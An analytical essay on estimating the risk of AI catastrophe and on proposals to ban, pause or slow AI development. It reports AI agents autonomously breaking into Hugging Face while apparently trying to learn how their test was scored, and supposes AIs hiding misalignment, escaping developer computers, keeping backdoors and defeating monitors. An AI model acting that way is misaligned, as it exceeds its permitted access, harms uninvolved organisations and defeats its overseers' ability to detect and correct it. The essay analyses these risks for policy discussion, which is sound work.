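Before the survival stories, people usually estimated the risk of doom by multiplying the probabilities of the premises in the case for it. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the risk that misaligned, power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Premise, supposing that those above it are true | Probability |
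|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best people at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
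| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith considered this a rough estimate, and his low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent but left the six original figures in the report. If a reader in 2026 thinks the first two premises have more or less come true and sets both to 100 percent, the product rises to about 10 percent.

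This argument has the same logical structure as the survival stories, even though it lists six things that must all happen for doom. Humanity escapes if any one of them fails, so the negation of each premise is a survival story. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the premises as reasons why people will be fine, gives them probabilities of 35, 20, 60, 35, 60 and 5 percent, and arrives at the same 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

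He got the same answer because he made the two versions consistent on purpose. Someone who answers only one of them may well be swayed by the wording. Imagine a person who is slightly sceptical of any detailed claim about the future and gives every such claim 40 percent. Faced with four premises that must all be true for doom, this person multiplies 0.4 four times and gets about 2.6 percent. Faced with the same four questions as survival stories, the person gives each story 40 percent and each failure 60 percent, and gets about 13 percent. (These numbers are illustrative.)

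Cappelen and colleagues welcome this effect up to a point. They want people who dismiss the risk to explain how humanity survives, not just criticize stories of destruction, and they observe that survival stories can be just as speculative. That demand is fair, but it doesn't make doom the default, and anyone who uses the framing to estimate the risk should do the calculation both ways.

Dividing the question more finely can also lower the estimated risk of doom in either framing. Carlsmith notes that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate. With survival stories, each extra story that has a real chance of success lowers it too.

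### When safeguards fail together

The formula for the four stories is a rule of probability, so it holds however the layers depend on one another. Its result can still be wrong if the probabilities put into it are wrong. The moderate optimist's 6.25 percent is right only if each later layer succeeds half the time when the earlier ones have failed.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each of the four layers fails 20 percent of the time in an easy world and 80 percent of the time in a hard one, and within each world the failures are independent. All four layers then fail in 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, of easy worlds and in 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, of hard ones. The overall chance of doom is the average of the two, about 20.6 percent. That is more than three times the 6.25 percent we would get by taking each layer's average failure rate, 50 percent, and multiplying the four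 together.

The formula gives the same answer once each figure accounts for the earlier failures. After the technical plateau has failed, the chance that the world is hard rises from 50 to 80 percent, so a ban fails 68 percent of the time. After two failures, the next layer fails 76.5 percent of the time, and after three, the last one fails 79.1 percent of the time. Multiplying 0.5 by these three figures gives 20.6 percent. Few people make such adjustments by instinct. Carlsmith warns that it is hard to properly imagine what one would believe if the earlier premises turned out true, and that people may treat premises as less correlated than they are.

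A race between developers could make the real world hard. Developers who are afraid of losing are less likely to accept a ban or to spend months on alignment or monitoring. Cappelen and colleagues describe the challenges to the stories as "structurally independent", but they acknowledge some overlap, because fallible safeguards are a problem for both alignment and oversight, and AIs in conflict with people are harder to control. Even if each layer has its own reason to fail, the layers can still fail at the same time.

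*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) estimates how much the chance of doom rises because oversight depends partly on alignment. People would probably use other AI to help oversee very powerful AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Grossi divides oversight methods into those that need aligned AI and those that don't, and treats the two groups as equally promising. If alignment fails, only the second group can work, so the chance of successful oversight falls from 50 to 25 percent. This raises the chance of doom by half, from 6.25 to about 9.4 percent. When Grossi also includes a group of methods that depend on a successful ban, the chance of doom is 10.4 percent.

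These figures depend on how many groups he makes, and a moderate optimist who chose 50 percent with the failure of alignment already in mind has no reason to change that estimate. His other point, that an attempt at one layer can damage another, is more useful because it concerns what people do rather than how they divide up a question. He suggests that after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, funding for nuclear research dried up and the world kept running older, less safe reactors. In the same way, a ban might cut off funding for AI research and then fail, leaving people with outdated tools for controlling whatever emerges.

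One safety layer's failure can also make another layer more likely to succeed. In a scenario from the survival stories paper, an AI in 2030 is able to destroy a small city, but a safety system stops it. Nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the old safety system and destroys humanity. Had the safety system failed in 2030, a ban would have been more likely. When layers are correlated in this way, the risk of doom is lower than multiplying their individual chances of failure would suggest.

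The same issue comes up within a single layer. Many developers rely on defence in depth, stacking several protections so that safety survives if some fail. If ten techniques each fail independently 10 percent of the time, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, they all fail 10 percent of the time, and nine of the ten add nothing. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or an unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that many techniques share the same weaknesses, with notable variation between them. Their analysis is theoretical, but they cite an experiment in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a "backdoor" that made a model misbehave whenever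 a trigger appeared in its prompt.

An intelligent opponent makes this worse, since it can look for conditions in which every protection fails. Beren (2023), in *The solution to alignment is many not one*, accepts that a powerful enough misaligned AI might break every protection at once, but expects it not to know exactly which ones it faces. That seems more convincing for secret monitoring than for published methods, which a model may have read about in training. Plateaus are less exposed to this problem because the AI that would break the protections is never built.

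Uncertainty about whether the world is easy or hard also affects how people report the risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put ranges on the conditional probabilities in a case for doom and got a best estimate of 1.6 percent. Bates argues that averages mislead when those ranges span several orders of magnitude, and would rather say that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. The easy and hard worlds could likewise be described accurately as an even chance that the risk is only 0.16 percent. But more than 99 percent of the probability of doom comes from the hard worlds, so anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention without knowing which world this is needs the average of 20.6 percent.

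### What the lists leave out

An incomplete list also biases the two methods in opposite directions. Dung (2025) explains in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that the survival method gives an upper bound on the probability of doom because it may omit ways to survive, while an argument like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound because it may omit paths to destruction. Carlsmith acknowledges this about his own estimate, since AI could seize power without all six of his premises being true. Dung recommends using both methods, partly because a lower bound above the upper bound would reveal a mistake.

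Carlsmith's revised estimate of more than 10 percent covers the years up to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, so the longer period should carry at least as much risk. Yet the moderate optimist's upper bound for that longer period is only 6.25 percent. A person could hold both views only by defining the outcome differently in each, for example by counting a permanent loss of political control as a catastrophe, as Carlsmith mostly does and Cappelen and colleagues do not.

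Dung's example of a neglected story is a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take control because others would stop it. Humans have failed to destroy humanity for a similar reason, since no individual is strong enough alone and large groups with that aim struggle to organise. In their published replies, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that it misses much. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by considering illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter. The friend could stay away for some other reason, but usually doesn't.

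Party guests are much more predictable than the arrival of superintelligence. Nobody has evidence that would settle how many unknown stories there are, but Grossi shows how much they could matter. If they have a combined 50 percent chance of saving humanity when the four known ones fail, the moderate optimist's risk halves to about 3.1 percent. If there are four unknown stories, each with a 50 percent chance, the risk drops to about 0.4 percent.

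An upper bound also depends on sound estimates for the listed stories. In the example of easy and hard worlds, multiplying four probabilities of one half gives an upper bound of 6.25 percent, but the true risk is 20.6 percent. Omitting stories makes the survival method overestimate risk, while ignoring correlations usually makes it underestimate risk. It is hard to say which error is larger.

### Three filters

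Alex Amadori works for ControlAI, an organisation that seeks international coordination to slow or stop progress towards superintelligence. In *The Three Filters*, he describes three dangers and argues that any plan for survival has to get past all of them.

- Great-power war: a state that expects to lose the race may attack its rival's power grid, support a coup or invade, and the fighting could escalate to nuclear war.
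- Misaligned AI: competition leads developers to make systems only as safe as customers and armies need in order to use them, until one of those systems kills everyone.
- Permanent dictatorship: whoever controls a superintelligence can establish a singleton, a single decision-making power that no one in the world can challenge.

Amadori complains that most plans deal with one danger and ignore the others. Even if alignment turned out to be easy, a government could seize the company that achieved it, or a rival state could start a war to prevent it. He gives no probabilities, but having to avoid every danger lowers the chance of success. If humanity had a 70 percent chance of avoiding each of the three dangers, independently, it would have about a 34 percent chance of avoiding them all. Completely solving one of the problems would raise that only to 49 percent.

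Shared causes lower the odds of success when one success would be enough, because the backups fail together, but raise them when everything has to go right, because the failures overlap. Amadori traces all three dangers to the same pressure to get superintelligence first, so they should tend to occur together. Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm or racing, and humanity passes each filter 90 percent of the time in a calm world and 50 percent in a racing one, for an average of 70 percent. Humanity then passes all three in 73 percent of calm worlds and 12.5 percent of racing ones, or about 43 percent overall, compared with 34 percent if the filters were independent.

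### Several routes with shared requirements

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they count different outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues ask whether AI destroys humanity. In their replies, they accept that a race could lead the United States and China into nuclear war before anyone built a powerful AI, but say their paper does not try to cover every way humanity might fail. Amadori counts both that war and a human dictatorship as failures. All four survival stories are ways past the misaligned-AI filter, but they get humanity past the other two filters less reliably.

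| Survival story | Great-power war | Misaligned AI | Permanent dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Possible, if states fight over a superintelligence that never arrives | Avoided | Less likely, though weaker AI could still help a dictator |
| Ban | Less likely if the powers agree, more likely if some impose it by force | Avoided while the ban holds | Depends on who enforces it |
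| Alignment | Possible before the work is finished | Avoided | Possible, since a dictator wants AI that obeys |
| Oversight | Possible before the work is finished | Avoided if it never fails | Possible, depending on who controls the systems |

On these accounts combined, success therefore requires at least one of the four stories to come true, no great-power war, and no permanent dictatorship. A moderate optimist puts the chance of getting past misaligned AI at 94 percent. If the chances of avoiding such a war and such a dictatorship are each, say, 70 percent, the overall chance of success is about 46 percent. Someone could be nearly sure that AI will not destroy humanity and still think a good outcome less likely than not.

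One success may not be enough even against AI alone. Vredenburgh argues that a technical plateau does not end accumulative risk, because AI systems that have stopped improving can keep making institutions more fragile. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such a world would not be a technical plateau in their sense, since its AI was evidently powerful enough to destroy humanity over a long period. Their answer preserves the rule that any one story is enough, but a plateau now has to arrive early enough to rule out slow disasters as well as sudden ones. It therefore deserves a lower probability than someone who pictured only a halt in progress would give it.

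Each of the other stories also has several requirements. For a ban to work, for example, people have to agree to it, catch violators and keep it in place for thousands of years. So there are several routes to success, each of which works only if all its requirements are met. The number of requirements the routes share matters most.

Take three routes with three requirements each, and give every requirement an independent 70 percent chance. These numbers are again illustrative.

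| Requirements that all three routes share | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| One | 61% |
| Two | 48% |
| All three | 34% |

If the routes have no requirements in common, they are real alternatives, and the optimism of the survival stories is mostly justified. Extra routes add nothing if they all share the same requirements, and the answer is then the same as for the three filters. When the routes share only some requirements, the chance of success can't exceed the chance that those shared requirements are met. For example, if every route needs the great powers to avoid war, and the chance of that is 70 percent, then no number of additional routes can lift the total above 70 percent. Avoiding a major war does seem to be a requirement that the routes share. Avoiding dictatorship is more necessary for routes that end with somebody in control of a superintelligence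 than for those where nobody builds one.

However, a single effort can sometimes help meet several requirements. Amadori proposes international coordination to slow or stop the race, together with wide public understanding of the danger, because he thinks this would relieve the pressure behind all three filters. In the example of calm and racing worlds, guaranteeing success at one filter raises the overall chance of success from 43 to 53 percent, while guaranteeing a calm world raises it to 73 percent.

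## Could AI stop improving, or be stopped?

In two of the four survival stories, nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, either because the science turns out to be too hard or because governments forbid it. Both are attractive because, unlike alignment and oversight, they don't require anyone to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. But people can do almost nothing to bring about a technical plateau, and they could achieve a moratorium only if rival governments agreed to it and kept it going for decades.

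### Will progress stall by itself?

One argument for a plateau is that the idea of superintelligence may not make sense. Intelligence covers many abilities, such as learning, planning and using language, and Cappelen and colleagues consider the possibility that these don't add up to a single quantity that can keep growing. A machine could then beat people at any number of tasks without being more intelligent overall. But this would not make people safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that a mind could think exactly as people do but a trillion times faster. Millions of AIs with only human abilities could also be a threat because of their numbers, if people put them in charge of much of the economy and many weapons.

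A more practical argument is that scaling, the usual method of improving AI by training ever larger models on ever more data, is nearing its limits. According to Persuasion's *Will Artificial Intelligence Hit a Wall?*, OpenAI found in November 2024 that its next large model, Orion, was only modestly better than the one before. An essay in Fortune (2025) took similar remarks by the investor Marc Andreessen as an early sign that scaling was hitting a wall. Sara Hooker's paper *On the slow death of scaling* adds that size matters less than people assumed. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* cites one of her examples, in which the model Aya 23 8B outperforms the older BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

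These writers were right that one method had slowed, but another had already begun to replace it. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, and finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason this way. The first reasoning model scored about 137. In November 2026 *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of the trend. Progress in mathematics was faster still. Early in 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved under 10 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a very difficult test, and within months its Fable 5 solved about 88 percent, 13 points more than a rival, according to The Decoder.

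The evidence of faster progress is strongest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check, so AI could still stall at, say, judging which research is worth doing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, looked for signs of a stall at Anthropic, and in November 2026 it reported no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. Globaia notes in its summary that this is a subjective judgement about one company, that METR had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

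AI progress could still hit a wall later. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, sees a "clear possibility" of this and worries that it could set off a financial crash. But Cappelen and his co-authors count only a plateau that lasts thousands of years and leaves AI too weak to destroy humanity, either on its own initiative or when used by terrorists. A shortage of data or money might hold AI back for only a decade or two, and every year of progress makes it less likely that a plateau would be low enough.

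Cappelen and his co-authors say people would need to do very little if AI truly plateaued, since the plateau would protect them whatever they did. Safety researchers could turn to smaller harms, such as misinformation. For everyone else, believing in a plateau mostly affects how much effort the danger deserves. For example, someone who gives a plateau a 30 percent chance should value alignment research, a ban and better defences against superintelligence about 30 percent less than they otherwise would, but should still rank the three in the same order.

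### Four scenarios and an off switch

The most detailed proposals for a moratorium come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent two decades mostly on technical alignment research before turning to policy in 2023. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rate how much of each major risk would remain under each response.

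| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | Washington races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little interference, much as in 2025 | High | High | Mid | Mid |
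| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states hold one another back by threatening to wreck AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Barnett and Scher favour Off Switch and Halt and consider the other three reckless. They use "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI everywhere, and "halt" to mean using it. This distinction lets them ask for less than a ban. A government that doubts the danger from misaligned AI might still want the switch, because being able to find and stop an AI project would also help against terrorists.

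One proposal for a halt has three stages. In the first, governments deal with any emergency, such as an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's computers. The second is a pause of months or years. The United States might begin it alone if its lead were large enough, and use the time to negotiate with China. The third is a moratorium that could last for decades.

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario as if it goes more or less as planned. They list the difficulty of implementing the halt as a drawback, but it does not raise any of the four risks in their table. An attempted halt that some countries resisted could easily carry more than a low risk of war. Barnett and Scher also concede that a halt is not a complete strategy, because it leaves open how AI development would eventually resume.

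### What governments would ban

Cappelen and colleagues describe three possible bans on AI, each more clearly defined than the one before but sacrificing much more. Governments could allow current systems and forbid anything much more capable, but people would argue endlessly about which systems were over the line. Governments could instead ban machine learning altogether, since it is the technique behind all the dangerous systems. Or they could ban artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages.

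MIRI's draft treaty tries to make the mildest of these precise by measuring the computation used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones above the limit. The drafters set it low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model.

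To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to know where the chips are, so the draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside monitored sites. (The H100 is a specialised AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The number is so small because even 16 chips would reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years, assuming each manages about 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice.

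Locating the chips already in use would take shipping records, power consumption data, intelligence work, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Inspectors would then check that the chips are running existing models and not training new ones. They would do this in person at first, and later perhaps with tamper-resistant devices on the chips.

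A limit on computation would fail if researchers kept finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a developer could get the results of a 10^24 run from a 10^22 run, which the treaty would not monitor, in a little over four years. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, this would take about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

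The treaty would therefore also ban research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade inspection. The drafters admit that banning research is "normally a bad idea", and they hope to keep the ban narrow, with exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars. They think it could be enforced because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Officials would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers. This seems less reliable than counting chips, because a new algorithm can start with one person's idea and a small experiment on legal hardware.

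The coalition would respond to open defiance first with export controls and sanctions, and could then disrupt the offending project by other means. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly, in an essay that Convergence Analysis quotes, that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

### How long it would have to last

MIRI wants a temporary ban. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves, experts agreed that the methods worked, and a cautious, internationally monitored project was ready to take over. They expect this to take decades, whereas other proposals call for a shorter pause followed by supervised development. A ban would have to last thousands of years to meet the standard of Cappelen and his co-authors, so generations that had never seen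 the danger would have to keep renewing a rule made long before they were born.

Even a few decades is a long time for a treaty that every major power must obey. If such a treaty had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year (again, an illustrative figure), it would have about a 55 percent chance of lasting 30 years and a 13 percent chance of lasting a century.

The treaty also becomes harder to write as AI improves. MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, allowed existing models to stay in use because MIRI judged them safe enough. The models of late 2026 have broken into companies and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. By MIRI's reasoning, once a trained model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. MIRI warned of this as a reason not to wait, because controls on running models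 would be much more invasive.

### Objections and replies

One objection to a ban is that no one will sign it. Whoever stops first loses money and perhaps military power, while everyone shares the risk from those who carry on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would delay AI progress by around six months, until the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between only the United States and China might delay it by a couple of years. They reply that the incentives change once leaders believe the danger. Nobody gains from being first to build something that kills them, so a leader who saw even a 10 percent chance of extinction would have reason to accept a ban that also bound the others.

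History gives this reply mixed support. Barnett and Scher mention the treaty banning biological weapons and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Convergence Analysis adds that countries have largely stopped the spread of nuclear weapons and reduced their total number, but have not given them up. AI is a harder case than any of these. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what a nuclear weapon does. The ozone-destroying chemicals had substitutes, whereas the most useful AI systems may be nearly the same as the most dangerous ones.

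A halt would also give up benefits. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, argues that humanity can get nearly all the benefits it really wants from weaker systems and build stronger ones later if they prove safe. He may be right in the long run, but people who are ill now cannot wait decades for a cure. A halt is justified only if the risk of continuing outweighs their loss, and someone who puts that risk at 1 percent could reasonably disagree about halting with someone who puts it at 50 percent.

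Others fear that a ban could serve a police state, since it would track researchers and put computing under central control. The drafters acknowledge this risk but think the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That comparison favours the ban only if someone would otherwise build a superintelligence that obeys them. If alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, those few people would not control it, and the danger from the present course is extinction.

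The ban might also collapse after twenty or thirty years. If research had stopped in the meantime, the race would restart roughly where it left off, and the world would have gained decades of work on safety. If research had continued in secret, or chips had piled up in monitored data centres, the race might restart much closer to superintelligence and move faster.

One answer is to dismantle the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the means of making them, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. Their draft treaty leaves the chips in place, partly so that people can keep using today's AI and partly because they doubt that governments would accept going further. Dismantling would make cheating rarer but more rewarding, because a hidden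 stock of chips that matters little while data centres are common might give its owner the only serious AI project on Earth once they are gone.

### Would it take an accident?

All of these replies assume that leaders take the danger seriously, and MIRI concedes that in 2025 they did not. Cappelen and colleagues see three ways this could change. People might reason their way to a ban, as they eventually did with slavery. Advanced AIs might persuade them, perhaps because the AIs did not want more powerful successors. Accidents might also convince people of the danger.

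An accident can convince people who ignored the arguments, and it can give rival governments an obvious thing to ban together. The *Hindenburg* fire ended the development of airships, and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant set back nuclear power in the United States although it injured no one. Yet cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody bans them. To lead to a ban, an accident would probably have to be large, clearly caused by AI, and not seem preventable by a small adjustment. Small accidents are likely but tend to change little, while an accident big enough to change everything is much less likely and might leave no survivors.

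An uncomfortable conclusion follows: preventing accidents may sometimes make humanity less safe. The authors illustrate this with a story they call the Crucial Scenario, in which a city is saved in 2030 but humanity is destroyed in 2040. They want safety researchers to spend more effort on "accident leveraging", which means making it more likely that an accident or near miss leads to a ban. This could include blaming the whole industry instead of a few bad actors, and perhaps preferring liability after the harm to licensing before it, because licensing prevents more accidents. They do not say that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one usually saves lives and may barely affect the chance of a ban.

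The argument could easily justify terrible choices. Suppose an accident would kill 100,000 people, and a lasting ban would lower the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, the ban would save 1.6 billion lives on average. Letting the accident happen would then save more lives than were lost if it raised the chance of a ban by more than about 0.006 percentage points. Nobody could measure an effect that small, or even be sure it was positive. People who let the accident happen based on such a guess would also be sacrificing the victims without their consent, which many moral views forbid even when it would save more lives.

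There are practical objections too. A frightened government might respond by building stronger AI of its own, and an accident that nobody tries to contain may not stay small. Campaigners might also fake an accident, but if anyone found out, people would stop believing real warnings.

Most of the conflict disappears if near misses are enough to persuade people. In the Crucial Scenario, the safety system works, but nobody reacts to the news that an AI nearly destroyed a city. Barnett and Scher therefore suggest staging safe demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and planning in advance how to turn an emergency into lasting rules instead of a local fix. None of this requires letting people die, but it does require that the public hear about near misses.

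### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, tested this idea in practice. On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked the company. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* calls it the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems on their own from start to finish. METR's *Brief independent investigation* found that about 700 agents took part, and their main aim was apparently to learn how their test was scored. Anthropic's disclosures followed, and CNN and The Indian Express later reported similar break-ins by models from Meta and Google.

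Some security experts had said that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and Fortune (2026) asked whether this attack was one. It clearly met one of the three conditions. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that there was "no human in the loop" and that nobody had intended the attack. But it killed no one, and it was easy to blame on human error, as the security company Recorded Future did in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. According to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*, the head of Hugging Face drew a lesson nearly opposite to MIRI's, saying that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions.

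Politicians in the United States responded quickly. On 23 July, members of the House unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make leading developers build a way to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order its use (Stan 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). This is close to the minimal off switch that Barnett and Scher had imagined, which works only within the United States. A second House bill, reported in September, would set security standards for AI agents (Sabin 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*).

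Senate negotiators from both parties considered going further, with a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Their draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked a separate safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, and none would have halted AI development.

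At a Senate hearing on 30 September, senators disagreed over the usual racing objection, that slowing down would give China the lead. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested making developers pay for the damage their systems cause, the kind of rule Cappelen and colleagues thought supporters of accident leveraging might prefer. A legal advocacy group sued to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and in November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

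LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people close to the Senate talks, the main motive for the bill was an Anthropic researcher's resignation over fears about AI. That is some evidence that argument can push senators to act, although the break-ins had probably made them more willing to listen. The weak response is also roughly what the accident theory predicts for an accident the size of the break-ins, so it doesn't show whether a much larger one would produce a ban.

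Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in Fortune (2026) that the public knew about the break-in only because both companies chose to disclose it. She added that none of the policies then in force for managing the risks of advanced models would have required them to tell even the government. Requiring developers to report such incidents would help campaigners for a ban without making accidents more likely.

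The companies changed what they said more than what they did. In a 2024 interview quoted by Cappelen and colleagues, Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained the lack of political action by saying, "We don't have clear and present danger". By September 2026 he was calling for the industry to slow down, but in November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record on Epoch's index.

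## Can superintelligence be built slowly under an international agreement?

Governments could also let AI development continue under agreed limits, slowly enough to check each step. The most detailed proposal of this kind is *AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the new scenario, the United States and China agree to hold back AI research, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

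The group calls this course Plan A and describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". It is written as a year-by-year story. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026): the American government makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes cheating when it benefits them. According to Lawfare, the group calls this method "scenario scrutiny" and uses it to test a policy by working out in detail how it might unfold. Richard Ngo, who helped critique the drafts, complained that readers struggle to tell which events are goals and which are there for realism (Zvi, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, 2026).

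### Four principles

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, summed up the plan as four principles in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

The first aim is to allow more time to make AI safe. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, after which each generation of AI could quickly build a better one. He doubts that a few months would be enough to make such systems safe. A misaligned AI might hide its flaws until it no longer needed to, so developers can't rely on noticing a problem and fixing it. They might also have to restart training several times with a different design.

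The second principle is total research transparency. AI companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. Outsiders could then spot unsafe practices and see which values a company was building into its AI.

The third principle is wide diffusion. Kokotajlo does not want a few chief executives, or one president, to control vast numbers of AIs that are far better than any the public can use. He thinks this principle mostly follows from the first two, because companies and countries that are behind can catch up if the leaders slow down and publish their methods.

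The fourth is reversibility. The world would keep building AI chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, a new race might start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as the old one. Kokotajlo therefore wants the parties to be able to destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down, a threat the scenario calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The threat may become less credible as the plan succeeds, because by the mid-2030s most people's income would depend on those data centres.

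### The timetable

| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The new president makes a deal with China, and large-scale AI research stops for about six months |
| Early 2030s | With inspections in place, both countries raise an agreed ceiling on AI capability at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses at AI that matches top human experts but works faster and more cheaply |
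| 2040 | People are confident enough in alignment to let AI control the most dangerous decisions, and superintelligence follows |

The date for superintelligence is flexible. Alexander says it comes so soon after the handover mainly to suit the story, and if alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Life during this "slowdown" would change faster than ever before. The American economy would grow by about 85 percent a year around 2032, and governments would then limit growth to one doubling per year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans would still have jobs. Everyone else would live on a "citizen's dividend", which would rise from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Zvi thinks these forecasts are too optimistic but that the plan would survive much slower growth. He is probably right that the safety measures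 would survive, but slower growth would leave less money for the dividend, which is part of why voters would keep supporting the plan.

### How each government would check on the other

Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both are trying to cheat. The governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, then find the existing ones. Most of those are in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records should lead to many of the rest. The proposal's estimate is that about 98.5 percent could be found. All of these chips would go to licensed data centres that inspectors from both countries could enter. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the equipment for checking compliance at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre.

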